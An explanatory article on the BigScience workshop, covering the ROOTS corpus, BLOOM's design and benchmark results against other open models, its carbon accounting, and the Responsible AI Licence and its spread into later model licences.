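# The BigScience workshop's influence on open language models and AI governance

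## What the BigScience workshop was and what it released

BigScience was a research workshop on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that makes open-source tools for language research, coordinated the workshop from May 2021 to May 2022. More than a thousand people joined, mostly as volunteers. They assembled ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages, and used it to train the model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022, and anyone who accepts its licence can download it.

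A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a passage of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

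Training runs real text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and their count measures its size. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training text is public. Anyone with the weights can run the model, examine it and train it further. An open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows use for any purpose. BigScience released BLOOM's code under Apache 2.0 but wrote a separate licence for the weights that forbids specific uses. By these definitions, BLOOM is an open-weight model, but the licence for its weights is not open-source.

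### From a computing grant to a workshop

The project began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 about what the Jean Zay supercomputer could do for AI research, according to *BigScience*, a retrospective by Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022). Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face talked with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that owns the computer, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the national computing centre that operates it. Jean Zay had nearly 2,700 GPUs, the chips used to train language models, and the three soon settled on a model of the order of 100 billion parameters.

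They complained that the companies with enough computing power to build such models kept them private. Academics could query GPT-3 but had no access to its training text or to the intermediate versions saved during training, so they could not investigate where its abilities and biases came from. BigScience's *Introduction*, a founding text, proposed following the example of particle physics, where many institutions share one large instrument, such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider. According to *BLOOM* (2024), the BigScience Workshop's main paper on the model, one non-corporate group outside China, the grassroots collective EleutherAI, was already developing large models of this type.

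In February 2021, Hugging Face and a group of French laboratories and companies applied for 5 million hours of GPU time. The trade publication ActuIA put that at a quarter of the machine's capacity, but a fifth may be closer, since its 2,700 GPUs would yield about 24 million hours if they ran continuously for a year. Hugging Face's release announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), gives the grant's estimated value as €3 million.

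The application named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's driving values. It promised that people outside the best-funded American industrial laboratories would help define, build and question a model of GPT-3's size. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had just warned of the risks of treating ever larger models as the main way to make progress, and Akiki and colleagues present BigScience partly as a response.

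The founders were French or based in France, and they invited researchers from elsewhere only after submitting the application. Once membership passed 200, they chose to organize as a research workshop because, according to BigScience's *Short history*, it was the most inclusive and flexible structure available.

### How the work ran

Membership grew quickly. In VentureBeat's *NLP needs to be open*, an article from the project's first year, the organisers counted more than 500 researchers in 45 countries and planned a model of up to 210 billion parameters. Over 1,200 people eventually registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for only 365 of them. Country counts also depend on who is included. The retrospective's figure of 38 covers contributors with a known place of residence, while the release announcement gives more than 70 for the project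 as a whole.

The organisers started with 10 proposed working groups and ended with 30. Some handled technical jobs, such as designing the model, splitting text into tokens and running the training. Others worked on data governance (the rules on who may collect, hold, share and withdraw training data), privacy, law, carbon emissions or biomedical text. Anyone could propose a new group by filling in a template in a shared document. Each group had chairs, who had to deliver a bare minimum if the volunteers left. For the data groups, that minimum was downloading Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The groups' self-government was limited. Wolf in particular could ask chairs to step down, and BigScience's document on the groups warned candidates to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness".

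Participants made decisions by consensus, which they distinguished from unanimity. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) describe discussions that continued until someone had answered every major objection. In a few cases, participants gave up on consensus and asked a core organiser to decide. Hugging Face contributed its own resources when a milestone was at risk, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have got as far without those resources. The engineering in particular depended on salaried staff. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits more than half a dozen of the company's full-time employees with running the training from start to finish, with help from engineers at Microsoft and NVIDIA.

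BigScience drew up an ethical charter meant to unite its participants. After months of fortnightly discussion, the drafters settled on five core values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. They did not rank the values or impose a single definition of each, and justified this with the Confucian idea of harmony, in which differing values coexist. The charter gave members the right to object to a value they disagreed with. The organisers put the final version to participants in a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for the meetings. The charter was also the starting point for the licence and the project's other rules.

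In January 2022 the legal group held a week-long hackathon with New York University's law faculty. Law students from around the world took questions that had come up in the working groups, such as whether copyright in a text carries over to a model trained on it, and answered them for nine jurisdictions, including Brazil, China, Japan and South Africa. The hackathon produced a legal playbook for language researchers.

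The volunteers had to have the training text ready when Jean Zay became available, and they could not move that date. Ideally they would have agreed on rules for the data, then looked for sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and then revised the rules based on what they found. Instead, the groups did much of this in parallel, "with more or less success", as Akiki and colleagues admit.

The engineers spent several months on a trial model of 104 billion parameters that never trained properly. They blamed the number format, which overflowed on values above about 65,000. The final run used newer chips, NVIDIA A100s, which support a format with a far wider range, and the problem went away. Training ran from 11 March to 6 July 2022, so the model was still unfinished when the workshop held its closing event on 27 May. The public release followed on 12 July.

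### BLOOM in figures

The main specifications, from the *BLOOM* paper, are these:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion; five smaller versions have 560 million to 7.1 billion |
| Languages | 46 natural, 13 programming |
| Training text | 1.61 terabytes (ROOTS) |
| Tokens processed | 366 billion |
| Hardware | 384 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, with spares |
| Training time | about 3.5 months |
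| Computing time | 1,082,990 hours |

Other accounts of BLOOM have different numbers, and most of the differences are matters of counting. A figure of 59 languages adds the programming languages to the natural ones. (The 46 natural languages include simplified and traditional Chinese as separate entries.)

Sources usually give BLOOM's token count as either 350 or 366 billion. The lower figure is the size of the ROOTS collection, which contains about 341 billion tokens and which Hugging Face's model card rounds to 350 billion "unique tokens". The higher figure is the number of tokens used in training. While BLOOM was in training, other researchers published new estimates of how much text a model of a given size should process, and the team responded by training on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which brought the total from 341 to 366 billion.

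Sources differ on the computing time used for training. GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) gives 5 million hours, almost five times the paper's figure. But 384 GPUs running for 117 days come to about 1.08 million hours, which agrees with the paper. The founders had applied for 5 million hours, which also had to cover trial runs and smaller models.

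### How the volunteers built ROOTS

ROOTS consists of 498 datasets. By volume, 62 per cent of the text comes from sources that participants chose and documented, and 38 per cent comes from a general web crawl (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*).

The choice of languages depended on who took part. The organisers began with eight of the most widely spoken languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting sources and guiding the processing.

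To find sources, the data groups ran hackathons with local communities, including Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, and Machine Learning Tokyo. Participants entered 252 sources in a shared catalogue, with at least 21 for each language category. They also nominated websites. The team extracted pages from Common Crawl's archived snapshots of these sites instead of visiting them directly, and recovered usable text from 539 of 614 domains. Code came from the hosting site GitHub, but a processing bug restricted the selection to files under the GPL family of open-source licences.

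Part of the hand-picked 62 per cent is also web text, and some of it comes from the same archive as the other 38 per cent, but a person who knew the language proposed each hand-picked site.

The remaining 38 per cent comes from OSCAR, a ready-made extract of Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues write that they included it because the volunteers were otherwise about a third short of the text their computing budget called for, and because a model trained on no general web crawl would have been hard to compare with earlier ones. They used OSCAR only for 13 languages in which native speakers could set the filters against spam, pornography and machine-generated pages. The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque documents and 49 per cent of the Bengali ones. The team then deleted duplicated passages and blanked out e-mail addresses, phone numbers and similar personal details.

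English makes up 30 per cent of the finished collection, simplified Chinese 16 per cent, French 13 per cent, Spanish 11 per cent and code roughly 11 per cent. The 22 languages of sub-Saharan Africa are nearly half of the natural languages included, but together they supply only about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.03 per cent of the text. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella.

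### What came out

BLOOM and ROOTS were the main products, but the workshop left a good deal more:

- Saved states of BLOOM from the middle of its training, and BLOOMZ, a version with further training on tasks phrased as instructions.
- A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) for the weights, along with the charter and the legal playbook.
- Direct downloads of 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS; licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians held back the others.
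- Software for cleaning text, for training at this scale and for testing models, including PromptSource, a toolkit for writing and sharing the instructions that people give to a model.
- At least 16 further papers, and two follow-up projects, BigCode and BigLAM.

### What counts as evidence of influence

The founders hoped people would judge BigScience by its long-term effect on the field. There are four kinds of evidence about this effect, some stronger than others.

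Copied text or code is the strongest evidence of influence. If another developer's licence repeats BigScience's clauses word for word, or another team trains on parts of ROOTS, anyone can compare the two and see what was reused. Copying can be trivial, so it also matters how much the later work depended on the copied material.

Some of the workshop's people and projects carried on after it ended, as with BigCode. This continuity shows that the workshop's methods outlived it, but it is weaker evidence that the workshop influenced outsiders, since the same people might have done similar work anyway.

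A third kind is explicit acknowledgement, where a later project names BigScience as a source or an example to follow. BigScience also acknowledged its own predecessors. The opening part of *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) credits CERN, EleutherAI and Masakhane, among others. Such acknowledgements are informative when they identify what a project took from an earlier one, and less so when they are a courtesy.

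Coming first is the weakest evidence that BigScience influenced later projects. GENCI's president, Philippe Lavocat, called it "a world first", but a later project may resemble BigScience because both faced the same problem or borrowed from a third project. EleutherAI was building large models outside the big companies before BigScience existed, so a later open model could have followed either example, or neither.

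## How BLOOM compares with other open language models

BLOOM was one of several large models that outsiders could examine in 2022. EleutherAI described GPT-NeoX-20B in April, and Meta announced OPT-175B in May, two months before BigScience released BLOOM. Meta's LLaMA followed in February 2023. The table lists the largest model from each project.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Who could get the weights | Also published |
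|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | April 2022 | 20 billion | about 470 billion | 24 | Anyone, under a permissive licence | Code, training text, saved states from every 1,000 steps |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion (planned) | 1.7 | Researchers on request, under a non-commercial licence | Code, logbook, smaller models |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | Anyone, under a RAIL | Code, logs, saved states, part of the training text |
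| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | The research community | Sources and proportions of the training text |

The token count for GPT-NeoX is its 150,000 training steps multiplied by the 3.15 million tokens in each step. The count for OPT is the length of its training schedule. OPT's text collection held only 180 billion tokens, so the model would have trained on much of the text more than once.

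The two earlier projects disagreed about who should have the weights. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) argued that secrecy does little to prevent misuse and mainly keeps outside researchers from studying the models. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) at Meta were more cautious and considered the technology premature for commercial deployment. They released the versions with up to 66 billion parameters but made researchers apply for the largest. Of these four models, BLOOM was the first of GPT-3's size that anyone could download without applying. It was also the only one built for many languages, as the others were trained mostly on English.

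### Results on tests

BigScience compared BLOOM with OPT-175B on part of SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks. When the models received only an instruction, BLOOM generally scored lower. When they also received one worked example, BLOOM led on four tasks and matched OPT on the rest, according to the *BLOOM* paper. The lead is weak evidence because on three of those four tasks, at least one model did not clearly do better than guessing.

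HELM, a benchmark run by researchers at Stanford, gave models five examples per task, again in English. BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 but less accurate than OPT and several newer commercial models. It was among the best models on HELM's measure of fairness, but its output was slightly more toxic than average.

HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python programs and then runs them, allows a comparison with both GPT-NeoX and LLaMA. These are the percentages of problems solved, from the BLOOM and LLaMA papers:

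| Model | Parameters | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 15.4 | 41.2 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 15.5 | 55.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 15.8 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 23.7 | 79.3 |

BLOOM did no better than GPT-NeoX on the first attempt, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. Seven months after BLOOM's release, a LLaMA model less than a tenth the size got about the same results.

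BLOOM did better in languages other than English. It beat OPT-175B in a nine-language test of summarising articles, though this was an easy comparison because OPT was trained mostly on English. A harder comparison was with the 615-million-parameter version of M2M-100, which Meta built specifically for translation. BigScience scored both models with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. BLOOM scored higher from Swahili into English (37.4 to 30.4), but M2M-100 scored higher from English into Swahili (26.9 to 20.5). Both failed on Yoruba, scoring about 4 into English and under 3 from English, even though BLOOM's training data, ROOTS, included Yoruba.

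In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) named OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM as exceptions to the habit of training on private data, but added that none was "competitive with PaLM-62B or Chinchilla", two models from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. Their list of comparison models includes OPT and two older EleutherAI models but not BLOOM. LLaMA and BLOOM can be compared indirectly through GPT-3, which BLOOM roughly equalled on HELM. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most tests, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (46.9 per cent to 43.9).

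BLOOM needed more hardware than LLaMA-13B, which ran on a single GPU. BLOOM's weights alone take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and BigScience's online demonstration used 16 GPUs. Many of the researchers BigScience hoped to reach could download BLOOM but had no machine that could run it.

Open-weight models have since come much closer to the best commercial ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The researcher Nathan Lambert's list of key open-weight models, from his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), starts with LLaMA and leaves out all three of the 2022 models in the table, though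 it is only one person's selection.

### Why BLOOM fell behind

BigScience had a fixed amount of computing time to divide between a larger model and more text. A standard approximation describes the trade-off:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With $C$ fixed, doubling the size of the model halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

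The architecture group trained a series of small models and extrapolated from them, as Le Scao, Wang and colleagues explain in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). The results agreed with OpenAI's widely used 2020 estimates and pointed to a model with 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter. The group rejected this split because the smaller languages would have received too little text. It aimed instead for 300 to 400 billion tokens, which left enough computing for 160 to 200 billion parameters. The final model was trained on 2.1 tokens per parameter.

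BLOOM's ratio of training tokens to parameters was five times what the group's own extrapolation recommended, but still far too low. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published during BLOOM's training, found that models should be smaller and trained on much more text. Touvron and colleagues cite its recommendation as 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters, or 20 per parameter. Le Scao and colleagues calculate that, for BigScience's budget, the study would have suggested about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. They note that their extrapolation had not accounted for the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training.

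LLaMA-65B was trained on 21 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained its smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues reasoned that following the Chinchilla advice minimises the cost of training, but that a smaller model also saves money for anyone who runs it many times.

BigScience could not easily have followed the new advice even if it had arrived earlier. Training on a trillion tokens would have meant going through ROOTS about three times, and Le Scao and colleagues doubted that they could have found enough good multilingual text to avoid the repetition. Repetition might have been tolerable, since EleutherAI saw no harm to GPT-NeoX's predictions when the model began a second pass through its training text, but three passes would have been risky.

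A good ratio of training tokens to parameters cannot make up for too little computing. GPT-NeoX had 24 tokens per parameter but, by the formula above, only about a seventh of BLOOM's computing. It scored 33.6 per cent on MMLU, ten points below GPT-3, which had 1.7 tokens per parameter. LLaMA-65B had both a good ratio and a large amount of computing. Its training took 1.02 million GPU-hours, slightly less than BLOOM's 1.08 million, but the formula gives it about 40 per cent more useful computing. One reason is that Meta's engineers stored intermediate results that training software often discards to save memory and then recalculates.

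BigScience's experiments also measured the cost of other choices. The group trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over 27 English tasks, on which guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Each row of this table has its own baseline:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 13 languages instead of English alone | 41.7 | 38.6 |
| Training on OSCAR instead of the Pile | 42.8 | 41.7 |
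| Adding a normalisation layer after the input | 43.5 | 42.2 |

Covering many languages reduced performance the most. The English-only model beat guessing by 8.4 points and the multilingual one by 5.2, an advantage more than a third smaller. The drop may have been smaller in BLOOM itself. In a separate series of multilingual models, the smaller ones got worse at languages such as Malayalam and Telugu late in training, while the largest kept improving in every language.

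Data quality also mattered. The Pile, EleutherAI's English collection, mixes web pages with books, academic papers and code, while OSCAR contains only web text. A 13-billion-parameter model that BigScience trained on OSCAR did worse than an OpenAI model about half its size, and the group blamed the quality of OSCAR's English. But BLOOM used a later, better version of OSCAR than these tests did, and most of ROOTS came from the more varied kinds of sources that had worked better in the experiments.

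BigScience kept the extra normalisation layer in BLOOM as a precaution, even though it reduced accuracy. The layer rescales the numbers entering the model, and it had stabilised a trial run with 104 billion parameters. The *BLOOM* paper acknowledges that the new number format may have made the layer unnecessary.

BigScience could do only one full-size training run, so no experiment shows how much each design choice hurt BLOOM's performance. OPT was nearly the same size and had an even lower ratio of tokens to parameters. It learned almost entirely from English, but was only somewhat better than BLOOM in English. Both performed much worse than LLaMA-65B. This suggests that training on too little text for its size hurt BLOOM more than covering many languages did, although LLaMA's extra computing and different data also contributed to its lead.

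### What other developers took from it

LLaMA shows how a later model could resemble BigScience's work without drawing on it. Le Scao and colleagues had tested SwiGLU, an activation function that did slightly better than the standard one. They left it out of BLOOM because it ran slowly at first, but later traced the slowdown to an awkward layer size and recommended SwiGLU for future models. Meta used SwiGLU in LLaMA a few months later, but Touvron and colleagues credit Google's PaLM for the idea.

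BigScience had chosen a method called ALiBi to encode word order after it beat the alternatives, with 43.7 per cent accuracy against 41.5 for rotary embeddings. Meta instead used rotary embeddings in LLaMA and credited EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. LLaMA's training text also included the Books3 section of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. On this evidence, EleutherAI contributed more to LLaMA than BigScience did.

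BigScience tested BLOOM with software that extended EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, and Stella Biderman, a lead author on EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, also worked on BLOOM. This overlap makes it hard to tell which of the two projects influenced a later open model.

BigScience's work on training models to follow instructions has a clearer claim to early influence. A newly trained language model continues text and often fails to do what a user asks. In 2021, BigScience participants wrote more than 2,000 prompts that phrased tasks from over 170 English datasets as ordinary requests. They trained an existing model on the resulting data to produce T0, which outperformed models ten times larger on tasks it had not been trained on. Both Zhang and colleagues and Black and colleagues cite T0 among the first studies of this kind of training, alongside work by Google researchers. Zhang and colleagues left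 such training to future work, and OPT-IML, a version of OPT trained on instructions, followed later in 2022.

BLOOMZ extended the method to other languages. Its training data, xP3, covers 83 datasets, 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, including translation and question answering. A second version of the data uses prompts machine-translated from English into each dataset's own language. BigScience trained BLOOM on 13 billion tokens of this material, although performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion.

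When asked to judge, without examples, whether one sentence follows from another, BLOOM scored close to chance. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on the xP3 collection of tasks, did far better on such tasks in several languages, including on datasets left out of its training. However, the first-attempt score for writing programs fell from 15.5 per cent with BLOOM to 12.1 per cent with BLOOMZ. BigScience attributes this drop to xP3 containing tasks about code but little practice in completing it.

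Participants also adapted two smaller versions of BLOOM to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and make it searchable. The 7.1-billion-parameter version set records on several multilingual tests. This shows that BLOOM was a useful starting point, but it doesn't show that outsiders adopted it, since participants did the work.

### Documentation and carbon accounting

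BigScience published its training logs while BLOOM was still being trained. A footnote in Meta's OPT paper links to them, so Meta's researchers knew of the logs by May 2022. Meta released its own logbook with the paper, which reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures in two months. The researchers do not say that BigScience gave them the idea, and they cite publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and from the American standards agency NIST.

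The BLOOM records describe a calmer run, with one or two GPU failures a week and a single spike in the error, after which the model soon recovered. The architecture group also published its test models and the notes of its weekly meetings. Participants from several working groups wrote the model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limits, mostly in live sessions. They wrote similar cards for each saved state of the model.

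The carbon accounting went beyond the usual practice of counting only the electricity used in training. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, who published the full analysis separately, included the manufacture of the equipment and the power that the computing cluster drew while idle. The total for BLOOM's training was about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

- 25 tonnes from the electricity that training consumed
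- 45 tonnes from idle equipment
- 11 tonnes from manufacturing

A conventional estimate would therefore have left out more than two-thirds of the total. The final run produced about 37 per cent of the emissions from all the workshop's computing on Jean Zay, and trial runs and tests produced the rest.

Training BLOOM took more electricity than training OPT, 433 megawatt-hours against 324, but that electricity produced about a third of the emissions because France's power supply is largely nuclear. This advantage disappeared when Touvron and colleagues at Meta recalculated each model's emissions using the average for the American grid, which gave 183 tonnes for BLOOM, 173 for LLaMA-65B and 137 for OPT. Their formula, taken from another study, leaves out manufacturing and idle power, which BigScience's broader method included.

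Full disclosure of training data has not become normal among leading open-weight models either. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, specifies what developers must disclose about training data for a model to count as open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none met this requirement. A smaller group of developers does publish data and code along with the weights. Lambert lists EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project. Hugging Face is directly linked to BigScience, but EleutherAI was already publishing its training text before BLOOM existed.

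## The rules BigScience set for using its model and handling its data

BigScience wrote a licence for people who used BLOOM and separate rules for anyone who held or shared its training data, which was text. Other developers copied much of the licence word for word. The data rules were more ambitious, and BigScience itself could follow only some of them.

### The licence

Licences that restrict the use of AI are older than BLOOM. A volunteer group called the RAIL Initiative has promoted them since 2019, according to slides by the Critical Science Reading Group, *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025). Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues made the academic case for them in a 2022 paper, and Contractor also belonged to BigScience's model governance group. BigScience contributed a licence of this kind for a large language model that people could redistribute freely. Users kept asking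 whether BLOOM was open, and this confusion led to the name "Open RAIL", according to the RAIL Initiative's August 2022 announcement, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

The licence, dated 19 May 2022, grants anyone a free, permanent and worldwide right to copy, modify and share BLOOM, including in commercial products. In return, users accept 13 restrictions, listed in Attachment A. Most concern harm to people, such as harassment, discrimination and lies meant to hurt someone. Others ban whole fields of use regardless of intent, such as giving medical advice or helping the police predict who will commit a crime.

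Clause 4a requires anyone who passes on BLOOM, or a model derived from it, to pass on the licence's restrictions too. A company that trains BLOOM further and sells the result can write its own commercial terms, but they must include the 13 restrictions as an enforceable provision. A customer who builds a chatbot on the company's model must in turn apply them to the chatbot's users. The duty also covers anyone who offers BLOOM as an online service without handing over the weights, and anyone who trains another model on BLOOM's output to imitate it. Copyleft software licences such as the GPL also bind later users, but they require people who share a modified program to keep it under the same licence, while BigScience required people to keep only the restrictions.

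### Copies in later licences

In August 2022, BigScience published a general version of the licence for use with any AI model. It is dated four days before *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The RAIL Initiative describes the Stable Diffusion licence as an adaptation of BLOOM's, and the wording confirms this. Clause 4a is the same, and 11 of the 13 restrictions reappear unchanged or with small changes.

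The Chinese company DeepSeek (2023) reused whole passages of BLOOM's licence in its own model licence of October 2023. DeepSeek's licence lacks four of BLOOM's restrictions, but the company probably removed only two of them. The opening paragraphs repeat sentences found in Stable Diffusion's licence but in neither of BigScience's, so DeepSeek seems to have started from Stable Diffusion's text, which already lacked the other two restrictions.

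| Restriction | BLOOM, May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | DeepSeek, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine shared restrictions, including harassment, discrimination and harm to minors | Yes | Yes | Yes, some reworded |
| Machine-made content without a disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Impersonation | Yes | No | No |
| Medical advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement, justice and immigration | Yes | Yes | No |
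| Military use | No | No | Yes |
| Content barred by regulators | No | No | Yes |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 11 |

DeepSeek also placed disputes under Chinese law and gave the courts in Hangzhou sole jurisdiction. BLOOM's licence names no governing law at all.

Some of the shared wording is older than BigScience. The clauses that grant rights and disclaim liability largely follow Apache 2.0, so they are weak evidence that a later licence was derived from BLOOM's. The restriction on exploiting vulnerable groups closely follows the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. That wording passed from the draft into BigScience's licence, then into an image generator's licence, and then into a Chinese company's.

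The evidence of BigScience's influence is weaker for the licences of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) compared the harassment clauses in these licences with BigScience's. All three cover the same subject, but in different words. Meta also had its own precedent, having restricted the use of OPT-175B before BigScience released BLOOM. The RAIL Initiative counts the OPT-175B licence as a RAIL too, though one limited to research.

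### How many models carry such a licence

Two studies counted the licences on Hugging Face's model-hosting site: *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) and the 2025 study that compared the harassment clauses. The shares below exclude models with no licence, which were the majority in 2025.

| Date | Models under a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
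|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| May 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

After January 2024, the share of licensed models with a RAIL fell, even though their number almost doubled, because the total number of licensed models nearly quadrupled, from 174,163 to almost 650,000. By May 2025, 61.5 per cent of licensed models had an open-source licence.

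This comparison is fair only if both studies counted the same licences, and they probably counted much the same ones. The 2024 study put Llama 2 in a separate category. The 2025 study describes Llama and Gemma as RAIL models, so its 12.1 per cent might include them. But the reading group's slides list 77,022 models under six OpenRAIL labels on 12 June 2025, excluding Llama and Gemma, which is close to the 79,000 that the study's percentage implies.

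RAIL's promoters helped write both studies. Five of the twelve authors on the conference version of the first, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues' *Position* (2024), list Responsible AI Licenses as an affiliation. However, an outside count is consistent with their findings. *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers about 2.9 million models in May 2026. OpenRAIL was the third most common licence family, behind Apache and MIT, whereas RAILs had ranked second in January 2024. More than two-thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative.

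By the reading group's count, BigScience's two licences covered 3,499 models, under 5 per cent of the OpenRAIL total, while Stable Diffusion's original licence covered 28,613. Nearly half of the OpenRAIL models carried only a generic OpenRAIL label. Many developers probably used a RAIL because they had to, since anyone who shares a modified version of Stable Diffusion must keep its restrictions.

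Some prominent developers have since given up use restrictions. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence and moved V3 to the same licence in March 2025. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026. The Allen Institute dropped the use restrictions on Dolma, its collection of training text, which allowed it to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. But Stable Diffusion's developers tried an open-source licence and then returned to a RAIL.

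### Objections to use restrictions

The restrictions keep BLOOM's licence from counting as open-source. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative reviewed 13 AI systems while drafting its definition of open-source AI, and concluded that BLOOM would meet the definition if BigScience changed the licence. Contractor, a leading advocate of RAILs, was one of the two listed reviewers of BLOOM. In April 2026, Slashdot reported that the Free Software Foundation had called such licences unethical as well as nonfree.

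RAIL's promoters accept that its licences are not open source. McDuff and colleagues argued in 2024 that without such licences, many developers would have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. The RAIL Initiative adds that anyone whose harmless use is restricted can ask the licensor for permission. This is harder with BLOOM than with a company's model, because BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a workshop that held its closing event eight days after the date on the licence.

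People also disagree about which uses to forbid. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, has said he would oppose a ban on military use because he does not condemn fighting back against an attack. DeepSeek's licence has such a ban and BLOOM's does not. As developers add and drop clauses, users have more versions to read. The 2024 study found 77 clauses in seven licences and sorted them into 22 types. It proposed a tool that would let developers customise a licence from standard wording, with 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. In 14 months, people used the tool to generate more than 300 licences. Standard wording makes the licences easier to compare, but anyone who combines several models still has to check which restrictions apply.

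Developers who build a model into an application often drop the licence label that shows the model's restrictions. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licence labels from datasets to models on Hugging Face and on to applications on GitHub. When a model had an AI-specific licence, such as an OpenRAIL or Llama's, only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application kept that type of label. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, 314 had dropped its label. An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 35.5 per cent of all model-to-application steps replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

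A missing label does not prove a breach, because a developer could license an application's code under MIT and bind its users to the restrictions in separate terms. Jewitt and colleagues recorded labels, not full legal texts, but it seems unlikely that most of the 314 developers had written such terms. The study also covered only models that disclose their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues acknowledged that tools for checking compliance were "severely lacking" and called for new ones.

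It is also unclear who could sue a violator. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell pointed out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that clause 4a requires developers to make the restrictions enforceable but does not say by whom. If someone used a modified model to harass a person online, the victim might have no right to sue, and BigScience might not either. Mark Lemley and Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably does not protect model weights. If so, a licensor could rely only on contract law, which is weaker against people who never agreed to the terms.

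BLOOM's licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigScience has no practical way to switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that courts had not tested clauses of this kind, and no enforcement case seems to have become public since. Defenders reply that the restrictions still deter misuse because company lawyers make sure their employers follow the licences they accept. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can deter, but thinks a stronger licence would have let victims enforce it. Such deterrence would do little to stop an anonymous harasser.

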